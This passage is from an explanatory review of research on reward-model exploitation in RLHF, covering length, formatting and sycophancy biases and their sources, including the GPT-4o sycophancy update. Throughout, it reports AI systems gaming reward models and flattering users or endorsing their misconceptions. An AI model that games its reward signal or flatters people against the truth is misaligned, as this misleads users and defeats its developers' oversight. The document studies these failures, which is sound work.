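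The experimental results fit the formula well. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data don't distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$ at this size. For the two larger reward models trained on noiseless labels, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$.

Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a simulated rater that sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model. This reversed about a third of the labels, but the same curve fit nearly as well. Noisy raters are therefore compatible with the estimation-error view, provided their mistakes are random.

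The slow growth makes the view hard to act on. The formula describes attainable reward and doesn't directly describe exploits, but if exploits shrink at a similar pace, one could be pure estimation error and still remain in a reward model trained on the largest dataset a developer can afford.

### What a simulated rater leaves out

In the earlier decomposition, a simulated rater makes $r_{\text{int}}$ and $r_{\text{rater}}$ the same function, so the term for rater bias is zero by construction. If Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter rater favored long answers because it had learned from people who did, a reward model that copied this preference exactly would receive a perfect score, and a policy that became long-winded from training on it would count as improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting does not capture the mismatch between labels and what people intend, and they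 call this the main limitation of the work.

The noise experiment has the same limitation, because its random choices reversed labels without regard to length. If the mistakes had favored the longer answer, more comparisons would have reinforced the bias toward length instead of averaging it out. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the highest-rated checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter policy, trained by a direct judge of the same size, opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The simulated rater compared stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not penalize repetition across prompts. The researchers also used a different language model to compare policies trained by the two types of judge. That model chose the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the advantage they had with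 the simulated rater. The researchers present their results as progress toward a learned reference, not as evidence about human readers.

Despite this objection, these experiments establish that reward models can be exploited even without rater bias, and that larger reward models and more comparisons reduce this kind of exploitation. Only experiments with human labels can show how much of the length preference in an ordinary reward model is of this kind.

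### Length in a reward model trained on votes

Wang and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. They trained Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as reward models on their 15 million StackExchange pairs. Each model saw each pair only once, so it could not lower its loss by memorizing labels. They tested each model at intervals during training on 12 outside test sets.

Three of these sets are adversarial: one answer in each pair looks good but has a flaw, such as a planted factual error, a missed point or an unfinished part of the task. For all three model sizes, the loss on each of these sets fell as a power law in the number of training pairs, so each doubling of the data removed about the same fraction of the loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaknesses of this kind may stem from insufficient training data. Under a pure power law, the loss would keep falling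 toward zero, but it could level off at a low value beyond the range tested.

They then measured length directly. For pairs held out from the StackExchange data, they recorded which answer was longer, which one the model predicted would win and which one had more votes. The correlation between the model's predictions and length fell as the training data grew and was lower for larger models. The correlation with formatting marks such as headers and bold text was weaker to begin with and also fell. Both stayed higher than the same correlations for the voters' own choices. Part of that gap could come from rounding the predictions to yes or no.

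The decline came from improved accuracy on pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer. The model's accuracy on these pairs began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. On pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, it reached 82% very early and stayed roughly stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model first learns the pattern in most of the data, then has to find features that also account for the exceptions to lower its loss further.

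A reward model can lose its excess preference for length well before it predicts the votes perfectly. Suppose voters preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and the model was right on 82% of those pairs and 57% of the others. It would pick the longer answer in 66% of all pairs. If the second accuracy rose to 73% and the first stayed at 82%, it would pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs, just as the voters did, and its mistakes would favor short answers as often as long ones.

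The change also affects which answers the reward models select. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per prompt from a fixed 7-billion-parameter chatbot and had reward models from different stages of training choose the best. Later checkpoints chose shorter answers on average, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model did. The chatbot stayed the same, so the difference must come from the reward models. This result comes closer than any other evidence for this view to showing that a length exploit shrinks with scale.

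Reward models that start from the forum votes and then learn from ordinary preference data also seem to rely on style less. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on several public datasets, with and without the forum stage. They tested them on OffsetBias, one of the adversarial sets, and reported accuracy both as it stood and after style control. Their version of style control predicts the preferred answer from

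$$\sigma\big(u\,D + v \cdot Z\big)$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two scores and $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The regression picks the weights $u$ and $v$ that best predict the labels, so it can cancel a reward model's attraction to long or heavily formatted answers. If accuracy jumps when the style terms enter, style was probably misleading the reward model.

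| Model size | Preference dataset | Forum votes first | Accuracy (%) | With style control (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | No | 63.8 | 78.9 | 15.1 |
| 7B | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | Yes | 82.4 | 86.6 | 4.2 |
| 7B | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | No | 73.5 | 83.4 | 9.9 |
| 7B | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | Yes | 80.5 | 85.7 | 5.2 |
| 72B | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | No | 76.3 | 83.1 | 6.8 |
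| 72B | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | Yes | 85.8 | 89.8 | 4.0 |
| 72B | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | No | 83.2 | 87.9 | 4.7 |
| 72B | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | Yes | 81.9 | 87.5 | 5.6 |

The smallest model with the smallest dataset gains 15 points from style control. This gain falls to about 7 points with a larger model and about 4 with the forum votes. But for the largest model and dataset, the gain is about 5 points, and the forum votes don't reduce it. Rater bias could be keeping it from shrinking further. The test itself could also produce the gain, because if the correct answers in OffsetBias tend to be shorter, a regression with a length term will predict them better whatever the reward model has learned. On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, the gain at 72 billion parameters is under 3 points.

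The falling correlation doesn't show where the decline will end, either. Wang and colleagues compare the model with the voters, whose choices also correlate with length. On StackExchange, a longer reply usually took more effort to write and may well be better, so some of that correlation is deserved. Because the held-out pairs are not matched for quality, Wang and colleagues can't separate the deserved part from the voters' bias. The model's excess correlation over the voters' shrank, as estimation error should, but this could happen whether the voters' bias is zero or moderate.

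### Where more votes did not help

The results on subjective tests, which compare the reward model with raters' opinions on open-ended questions, are much less favorable to this view. Wang and colleagues used three such tests, with opinions from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and GPT-4 following written guidelines. At all three model sizes, the loss soon leveled off as the training data grew, and on some tests it rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's results differed from those of the two larger models, but there was no notable difference between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

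Wang and colleagues suspect that the raters in these tests are part of the problem. If a reward model stops favoring long answers but the raters don't, its measured loss rises even though it may have become more accurate. In one example they give, an Arena user compared two answers to the question of whether $a + c$ must divide $b + d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The user preferred a false proof that it must over a correct counterexample, in which 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 does not divide 13. The reward model scored the counterexample higher. The false proof was shorter, so a preference for length can't explain the user's mistake.

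The style-control results partly support their suspicion. Controlling for style made little difference on the HelpSteer2 annotators' labels, but it lowered the loss substantially on labels from Arena users and GPT-4, and by more as the reward model and its training data grew. One would expect this if the reward model was losing a style preference that these raters kept. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model also did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

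But even with style control, more training data did not lower the loss, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. Their controls cover only length and formatting, so raters may have other preferences that the forum voters don't share. It may also be that neither group is biased, and people who want a programming answer value different things from people chatting with an assistant.

A comparison of two automated benchmarks suggests that whether a reward model appears to keep improving with more training data depends on the grader's instructions. In Arena Hard, the grading model has to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise. In AlpacaEval, it only has to pick the best output from a human perspective. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model selected the answers, Arena Hard scores kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval scores peaked at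 0.6 million, and without style control they closely tracked the length of the selected answers.

This defense of the estimation-error view attributes the flat curves to biased preferences among Arena users and GPT-4. But developers train reward models on labels from such sources, and by the argument from maximum likelihood, a larger model trained on those labels would learn the biased preferences more accurately. The defense therefore works for StackExchange votes only if we accept that raters elsewhere are biased.

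Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that in subjective areas, improving reward models is "less about scaling pre-training data, but rather more about developing better annotation strategies". They also want developers to rely less on the deliberate judgments of a few people and more on choices that people make anyway, such as votes. Their evidence for scale is strongest where an answer can be checked, but they note that rules, retrieval and reference answers have already replaced the reward model for much of the work there.

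### How far the result extends

Forum votes are an unusual kind of preference data. StackExchange is moderated fairly strictly and has few very short replies. People write the replies, and longer ones take them more effort, whereas a chatbot can easily add three paragraphs. Length may therefore be a better sign of quality on the forum than in a chatbot's answers.

The forum that votes come from matters too. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was 84.4% for StackExchange, 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. The subject of the questions mattered little, since pairs from StackExchange's mathematics section alone gave 83.3%.

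The study offers only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because it does not measure agreement with the user. The argument by analogy from the adversarial tests is that a reward model that gets better at detecting factual errors should also get better at detecting answers that repeat the user's errors, and should then rely less on agreement as a proxy for quality.

The forum setting weakens that inference. In an ordinary preference dataset, the rater is often the user or plays the user's part, and may enjoy being agreed with. On StackExchange, most votes come from other readers. Wang and colleagues counted the asker's acceptance of a reply as just one additional upvote, so flattering the asker could do little to raise a reply's score. A reward model trained on these votes could be free of sycophancy because the voters never rewarded it. Its behavior at 15 million pairs would then be a poor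 guide to what happens when raters judge replies that flatter them.

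## The view that the exploits are inherited from raters

The opposing view is that reward models favor long and agreeable answers because the raters did. It corresponds to the curve that stays flat at $w$ in the worked example. The most direct evidence comes from the labels, because any pattern in them predates the reward model. Experiments on how people react to flattery help explain how such a pattern could arise.

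### Agreement as a predictor of choice

Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison produced a value $\phi_i$ of 1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

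$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry equation with the score difference replaced by a weighted sum of readable features. Each weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the raters rewarded feature $i$ when the other features were equal.

Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. This feature was always among the strongest predictors when Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

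The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The reward model may have relied on other features, but it was only slightly more accurate than the regression with its short list.

The belief feature doesn't record whether the user was right, so it counts agreement with users who were right along with sycophancy. The regression controls for truthfulness separately, but it relies on GPT-4's judgments, which include some mistakes. Because of those mistakes, the regression still attributes some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement, as in the example of ice cream and swimming pools. The result therefore shows that raters chose agreeable answers more often, but not how often they should have chosen them.

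Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found a similar bias in preference data toward a broader kind of sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's self-image. They counted three behaviors in preferred and rejected answers: validating the user's emotions, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's assumptions. For 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets, 38% of preferred answers validated the user's emotions and 58% hedged, against 33% and 54% of rejected answers. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, 5% of preferred answers validated the user's emotions and 47% hedged, against 4% and 41% of rejected answers. Preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's assumptions at about the same rate in both samples.

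These differences are small compared with the gap between finished chatbots and people. In response to general requests for advice, the 11 chatbots in the same study validated the user in 72% of their answers, while people did so in 22%. If the chatbots learned this from raters, training must have greatly enlarged a small preference, but they may also have learned much of it elsewhere.

### Length in Chatbot Arena votes

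The voters of Chatbot Arena provide a comparable estimate for length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, introduced the style-control regression that Wang and colleagues later adapted to reward models. It predicts a vote between chatbots A and B as

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot Z\big)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the two chatbots and $Z$ holds the differences in style between their answers. For length, the difference is divided by the sum, so an answer of 300 tokens against one of 200 has a relative lead of 0.2. The regression then measures each difference in standard deviations.

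The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong chatbots with the same formatting, an answer whose relative length was one standard deviation above average would win about 56% of the votes. Formatting mattered far less once length was controlled for.

The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression is also 56%, but the two figures describe different units and can't be ranked against each other. They suggest that style and agreement each move real votes by a few percentage points rather than deciding most of them.

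The length coefficient probably overstates rater bias as the worked example defines it. The terms $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ account for how good each chatbot is in general, but not for how good it was on a particular question. If a chatbot writes longer answers to the questions it answers better, some of the 0.249 reflects the quality of those answers. The StackExchange voters' preference for longer replies is ambiguous for the same reason.

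### Convincing mistakes

Raters who don't want agreement may still choose an agreeable answer because they can't tell that the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues examined this with 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health myths and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and GPT-4 generated the rest. The researchers sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true.

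In each test prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The answers were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

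The 95% result may reflect the sycophantic answers' detail more than their agreement with the user, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. Comparing two fully argued answers is fairer, but the researchers still gave sycophancy an advantage. They sampled 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, but did not select the explained corrections this way. They wanted to imitate what a very capable but sycophantic chatbot might write. The 45% therefore estimates how the reward model handles unusually persuasive mistakes, and ordinary agreeable answers would probably win less often.

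Sharma and colleagues had reasoned that more feedback would help if people prefer the truth. To test whether people do, the researchers asked five crowdworkers per pair to make the same choice between an explained correction and a sycophantic answer. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not check facts online or by other means, because the researchers wanted to know how well non-experts could supervise a chatbot unaided.

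Whether more labels help therefore depends on the question. If five independent raters each have a 60% chance of choosing the true answer, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will choose it only 32% of the time. A reward model that learns from many such raters similarly becomes more confident in whichever answer most of them choose, true or false. If it prefers the sycophantic answer on an easy misconception, more labels could correct the error, but on a hard one it may have learned the raters' judgment accurately.

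A second experiment suggests that Claude 2's reward model had the capacity to favor truthful answers. The researchers put a short exchange before each dialogue in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With its parameters and training data unchanged, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers from the same chatbot than it did without the exchange, at every level of selection up to the best of 32. Capacity error alone can't explain a preference that one request can reduce, but a shortage of informative comparisons could have led the reward model to make poor use of what it could detect.

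Even without the request, the reward model favored only some forms of sycophancy. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers made the chatbot less likely to defer to a user's wrong answer or repeat a false attribution. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated false attributions became more common, and so did feedback that followed the user's stated opinion of a text. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the optimization method as well as the reward model.

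The reward model still fell well short of ideal when mistakes were hard to spot. The researchers instructed a chatbot to agree with users, then picked the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers selected with Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an idealized selector that always preferred the truth. For many of these prompts, the chatbot had therefore produced a truthful answer, but the reward model chose a sycophantic one.

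### Rating an answer that flatters you

The crowdworkers in that study judged answers to a stranger's misconception. Many votes in Chatbot Arena come from people judging answers to their own questions, so these voters may have more to gain from being told they are right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal advice in which people rated answers that took their side more highly. In one, 804 participants read a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's leading verdict went against the poster in all four disputes used. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read a GPT-4o answer that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with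 a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify their actions or to condemn them.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Those who received sycophantic answers also rated themselves 62% more in the right in the imagined disputes and 25% more in the real ones, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

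The live experiment is weaker evidence of rater bias than the headline figures suggest. It compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably right to rate the condemning version lower. The imagined disputes avoid part of this problem because the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, yet they show the same 9% difference in rated quality. In both experiments, each participant saw only one version, so the ratings only suggest which answer participants would choose if they saw both.

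Participants' personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI did not significantly change how much they favored the sycophantic chatbot, and they described it as objective or fair about as often as the other one. A developer would therefore do little to remove the bias by replacing one group of users with another from the same population, or by asking users to choose the more objective answer if they can't tell which one it is.

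People don't like every form of sycophancy, though. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants across three studies read conversations between a chatbot and someone else. The paper divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (including excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Excitement was associated with favorable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavorable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. The participants were not the people being flattered, and the results are correlations, but they suggest that raters are more likely to reward warm agreement than obvious flattery. An inherited bias toward warm agreement would be harder for a developer to notice than one toward obvious flattery.

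### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained what had happened in two posts that year, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

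Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to these results, and its release process had no dedicated test for sycophancy. The user comparison had the same weakness as a held-out test labeled by the original raters.

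About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a shortage of ratings is an unlikely explanation for the tilt toward agreement. The episode fits the view that users pass on a bias toward agreement, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the change came from users. The episode is also evidence that labels differ, because OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently been discouraging the behavior that the user ratings encouraged.

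### Sycophancy learned before the preference stage

A chatbot's flattery is indirect evidence about raters, because the chatbot may have learned it before being trained on their preferences. Developers normally first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. The tests measured agreement with the user's opinions, excessive support in personal advice, and how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

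After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Sharma and colleagues had noticed something similar in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They added that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

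Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They averaged the differences between a model's internal activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers to get a direction associated with sycophancy, then measured how far each training example lay along it. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the preference data leaned toward sycophancy. The supervised fine-tuning data scored about as high overall and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples.

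OLMo 3 was the only family whose preference data clearly scored higher than its fine-tuning data, and the only one whose sycophancy rose on all three tests during the preference stage. Three families are too few to establish a relationship, but this is the pattern to expect if the effect of the preference stage depends on the dataset.

These results weaken the argument that chatbots flatter users because raters are biased. They provide little direct evidence about reward models, because the preference stage in all three families trained the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Raters may also have had an earlier influence, since other chatbots that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of those chatbots have not published their training recipes.

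### Agreement that was appropriate

The more serious objection is that the labels may sometimes favor agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore graded whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

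An automated grader placed each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. This margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on a separate set of 299 answers. Two other graders produced margins in the same direction.

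Many pairs were tied on agreeableness, which makes the margins look smaller than the underlying preference. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, so raters chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that weren't tied. The figure is also 59% for Chatbot Arena, whose margin is smaller because it has more ties, and 52% for Community Alignment. The 59% in the first two datasets is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' regression would allow for a single feature.

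The resemblance disappears when the claims are separated by type and validity. The table gives the margin in percentage points for each group with more than 100 examples.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
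| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

On valid factual claims, raters in all three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer, as a developer would hope. Invalid moral claims, such as a user's claim that it is fair to read a partner's messages in secret, are a better test of sycophancy. On these, the margin in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, the highest for any group in the table, but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

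Some of these groups may be small. With 100 pairs, half of them tied, the standard error would be about seven points. The Arena figure would still be clearly above zero, but the true values of the other two could be zero or have the opposite sign. The −2.3 is therefore not proof that Community Alignment's annotators penalize flattery on moral questions.

The effect of the stakes also differed by dataset. As the user's claim became more consequential, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. Apparently, Arena voters rewarded agreement most when a mistake could do the most harm, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers rewarded it least in those cases.

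### A bias that depends on the protocol

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to how each project collected its labels. Arena voters can pick whichever answer they like, whereas Community Alignment's focus on diverse values may encourage annotators to consider other points of view. The experiments on advice make this explanation plausible, because people have a reason to prefer an answer that defends their own conduct.

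However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and raters. Arena pairs usually come from two different chatbots, so the more agreeable answer may also come from the better one. Voters might also have rejected a correction because it was preachy or evasive. A proper test would give the same pairs to separate groups of raters under different instructions. Until someone does this, the 23.4 points are an estimate of how strongly Arena votes favor agreement on such claims, but some of that preference may have other causes.

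These findings rule out only the simplest version of the inherited view, in which people prefer flattery everywhere and any preference dataset will teach it. The Arena result on invalid moral claims is what we would expect to see in the labels if reward models inherited sycophancy from raters. But the bias depends on who the raters are, which claims they judge and what instructions they receive, so the rater bias $w$ has no single value that applies to human feedback in general.

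An average margin can also lead a reward model to learn something that no rater intended. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from claims where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data can still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, a form of shortcut learning.

The two explanations therefore predict different effects of scale for different datasets. A weak reward model trained on any of them would learn roughly the average preference for agreement. As it became better at recognizing invalid claims, it would learn how the raters treated those claims. With HH-RLHF labels, its preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims should fall, because the raters' margin on those claims is 3.4 points, compared with 10.6 overall. With Chatbot Arena labels it should rise, because the margin on those claims is 23.4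 points, compared with 8.6 overall. A larger reward model trained on Arena votes could become more sycophantic on moral questions even if its average preference for agreement did not change.

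## The view that reward models exaggerate a small preference in their data

A third view accepts that raters prefer length and agreement but holds that these preferences are too weak to explain how reward models behave. In the regressions on human choices, the preferences amounted to only a few percentage points. On this view, training turns a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the reward model, much as a rater bias of 0.1 became a learned weight of 0.317 in the worked example.

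A test of this view would compare a reward model's preference with the preference in its own training labels, measuring both in the same way and on answers of equal quality. No experiment does exactly this, and several results that look like exaggeration have other explanations.

### A tilt toward length and a reward that follows it

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, and Stack contains StackExchange votes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was told to make one of them unhelpful. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The researchers then sampled eight new answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' reward scores with their lengths. The average correlation was 0.72 for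 WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

A correlation of 0.72 between score and length can't be compared directly with a 55.7% win rate for longer answers. A reward model that had learned only WebGPT's slight preference for length would score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher, which corresponds to a 55.7% chance of winning. If that difference grew in proportion to the difference in length, score and length would correlate perfectly, even though the model had not exaggerated the preference. A high correlation therefore indicates that the reward model has learned little besides length. Consistent with this, the reward model for WebGPT predicted 61.5% of held-out choices, only about six points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The advantage over that rule was about 10 points on Stack and 17 on RLCD.

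Singhal and colleagues also trained each reward model for five passes over its data and recorded, for each training pair, how far it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on average. Most of these averages stayed near zero, so the models were undecided about most pairs. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not the rater had chosen that answer. The researchers suggest that a small number of easy pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer may dominate training.

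They left the first pass out of the averages, so this analysis doesn't show which pairs the models learned first. Wang and colleagues' experiment with forum votes is better evidence on that point, since accuracy on pairs where the longer reply had won plateaued very early. Confident mistakes alone don't establish exaggeration either, because a calibrated model that gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning should be wrong one time in five.

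Reward models can also learn to score longer answers lower. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which a short refusal is often the safer answer, the correlation between score and length was about −0.3. A reward model learns whichever relationship with length helps it predict the labels.

### Removing the tilt from the labels

If length bias comes from the data's small preference for longer answers, removing that preference should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues grouped the answer pairs by difference in length and discarded some until the longer answer won half the time in every group. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy dropped on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it was 52.6%, close to guessing.

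Balancing thus worked on the two datasets with human choices, though it had a downside. Part of the downside is a smaller dataset, because making the two outcomes equally common means discarding at least 11% of WebGPT's pairs and 26% of RLCD's. But the WebGPT model was barely better than chance without length to rely on, so it had probably learned very little else about quality.

Singhal and colleagues take the RLCD result as a sign that the bias may be difficult to eliminate. The reward model may instead have learned to recognize something like detail, which still distinguished good answers from bad ones in the balanced pairs and also makes newly sampled answers longer. A correlation across new samples can't show which explanation is right.

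Balancing can also overcorrect. Suppose raters have no length bias, and the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs because it is usually better. To balance the data, a developer discards a third of the pairs in which the longer answer won. When two answers are equally good, the shorter one now wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model that learns this accurately will penalize length when quality is equal, even though its scores have almost no overall correlation with length.

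A different change to the data better supports the idea that the learner exaggerates. Singhal and colleagues added pairs, equal in number to a quarter of the original data, that ranked an answer to the prompt above an answer to some other prompt. The correlations fell to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43, while accuracy held steady on RLCD and rose slightly on the other two. All the original labels remained, so the reward models had evidently been relying on length more than they needed to. However, the preferred answer in each added pair had been rejected in the original data, and the other had been chosen for its own prompt. Chosen answers tend to be longer, so the added pairs slightly favored shorter answers, which may explain some of the decline.

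### Formatting preferences from a few hundred pairs

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because one can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 200 answers with each of six patterns, removed the pattern, and had several models choose between the two versions. They also counted the patterns in the 700,000 pairs used to train one of these models, the 8-billion-parameter reward model FsfairX, so its choices can be roughly compared with its training data.

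| Pattern | Preferred answers with it (%) | Rejected answers with it (%) | Preferred share of all answers with it (%) | Win rate with FsfairX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40 | 1.74 | 58 | 95.5 |
| List | 14.99 | 10.77 | 58 | 68.5 |
| Link | 2.15 | 1.89 | 53 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58 | 5.19 | 52 | 59.5 |
| Exclamation | 15.41 | 15.93 | 49 | 28.5 |
| Emoji | 0.49 | 0.61 | 45 | 15 |

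For all six patterns, the reward model leaned in the same direction as its training data and further from 50%. Rounding the model's probabilities to yes-or-no choices could produce this by itself. The shares in the data also include pairs where both answers had the pattern, so for bold text, the preference in pairs where only one answer had it was probably stronger than 58%. But rounding doesn't explain why the win rate was 95.5% for bold text and 68.5% for lists, when both had the same share in the data. The average tilt in a dataset is evidently a poor guide to how strong a preference a reward model learns from it.

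Sometimes a small preference in the data seems to disappear in the trained model. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 scored for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, lists occur in 35% of the preferred answers and 28% of the rejected ones. Zephyr, a chatbot trained directly on UltraFeedback comparisons, implicitly scores answers, and lists won exactly half the time by those scores. But when Zhang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different scores, lists won 92.5% of the time. The starting model, the choice of pairs and the training method all differed, and any of them could explain the gap.

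In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained lists or bold text, then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version always labeled as better. With no added pairs, the reward model favored lists 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

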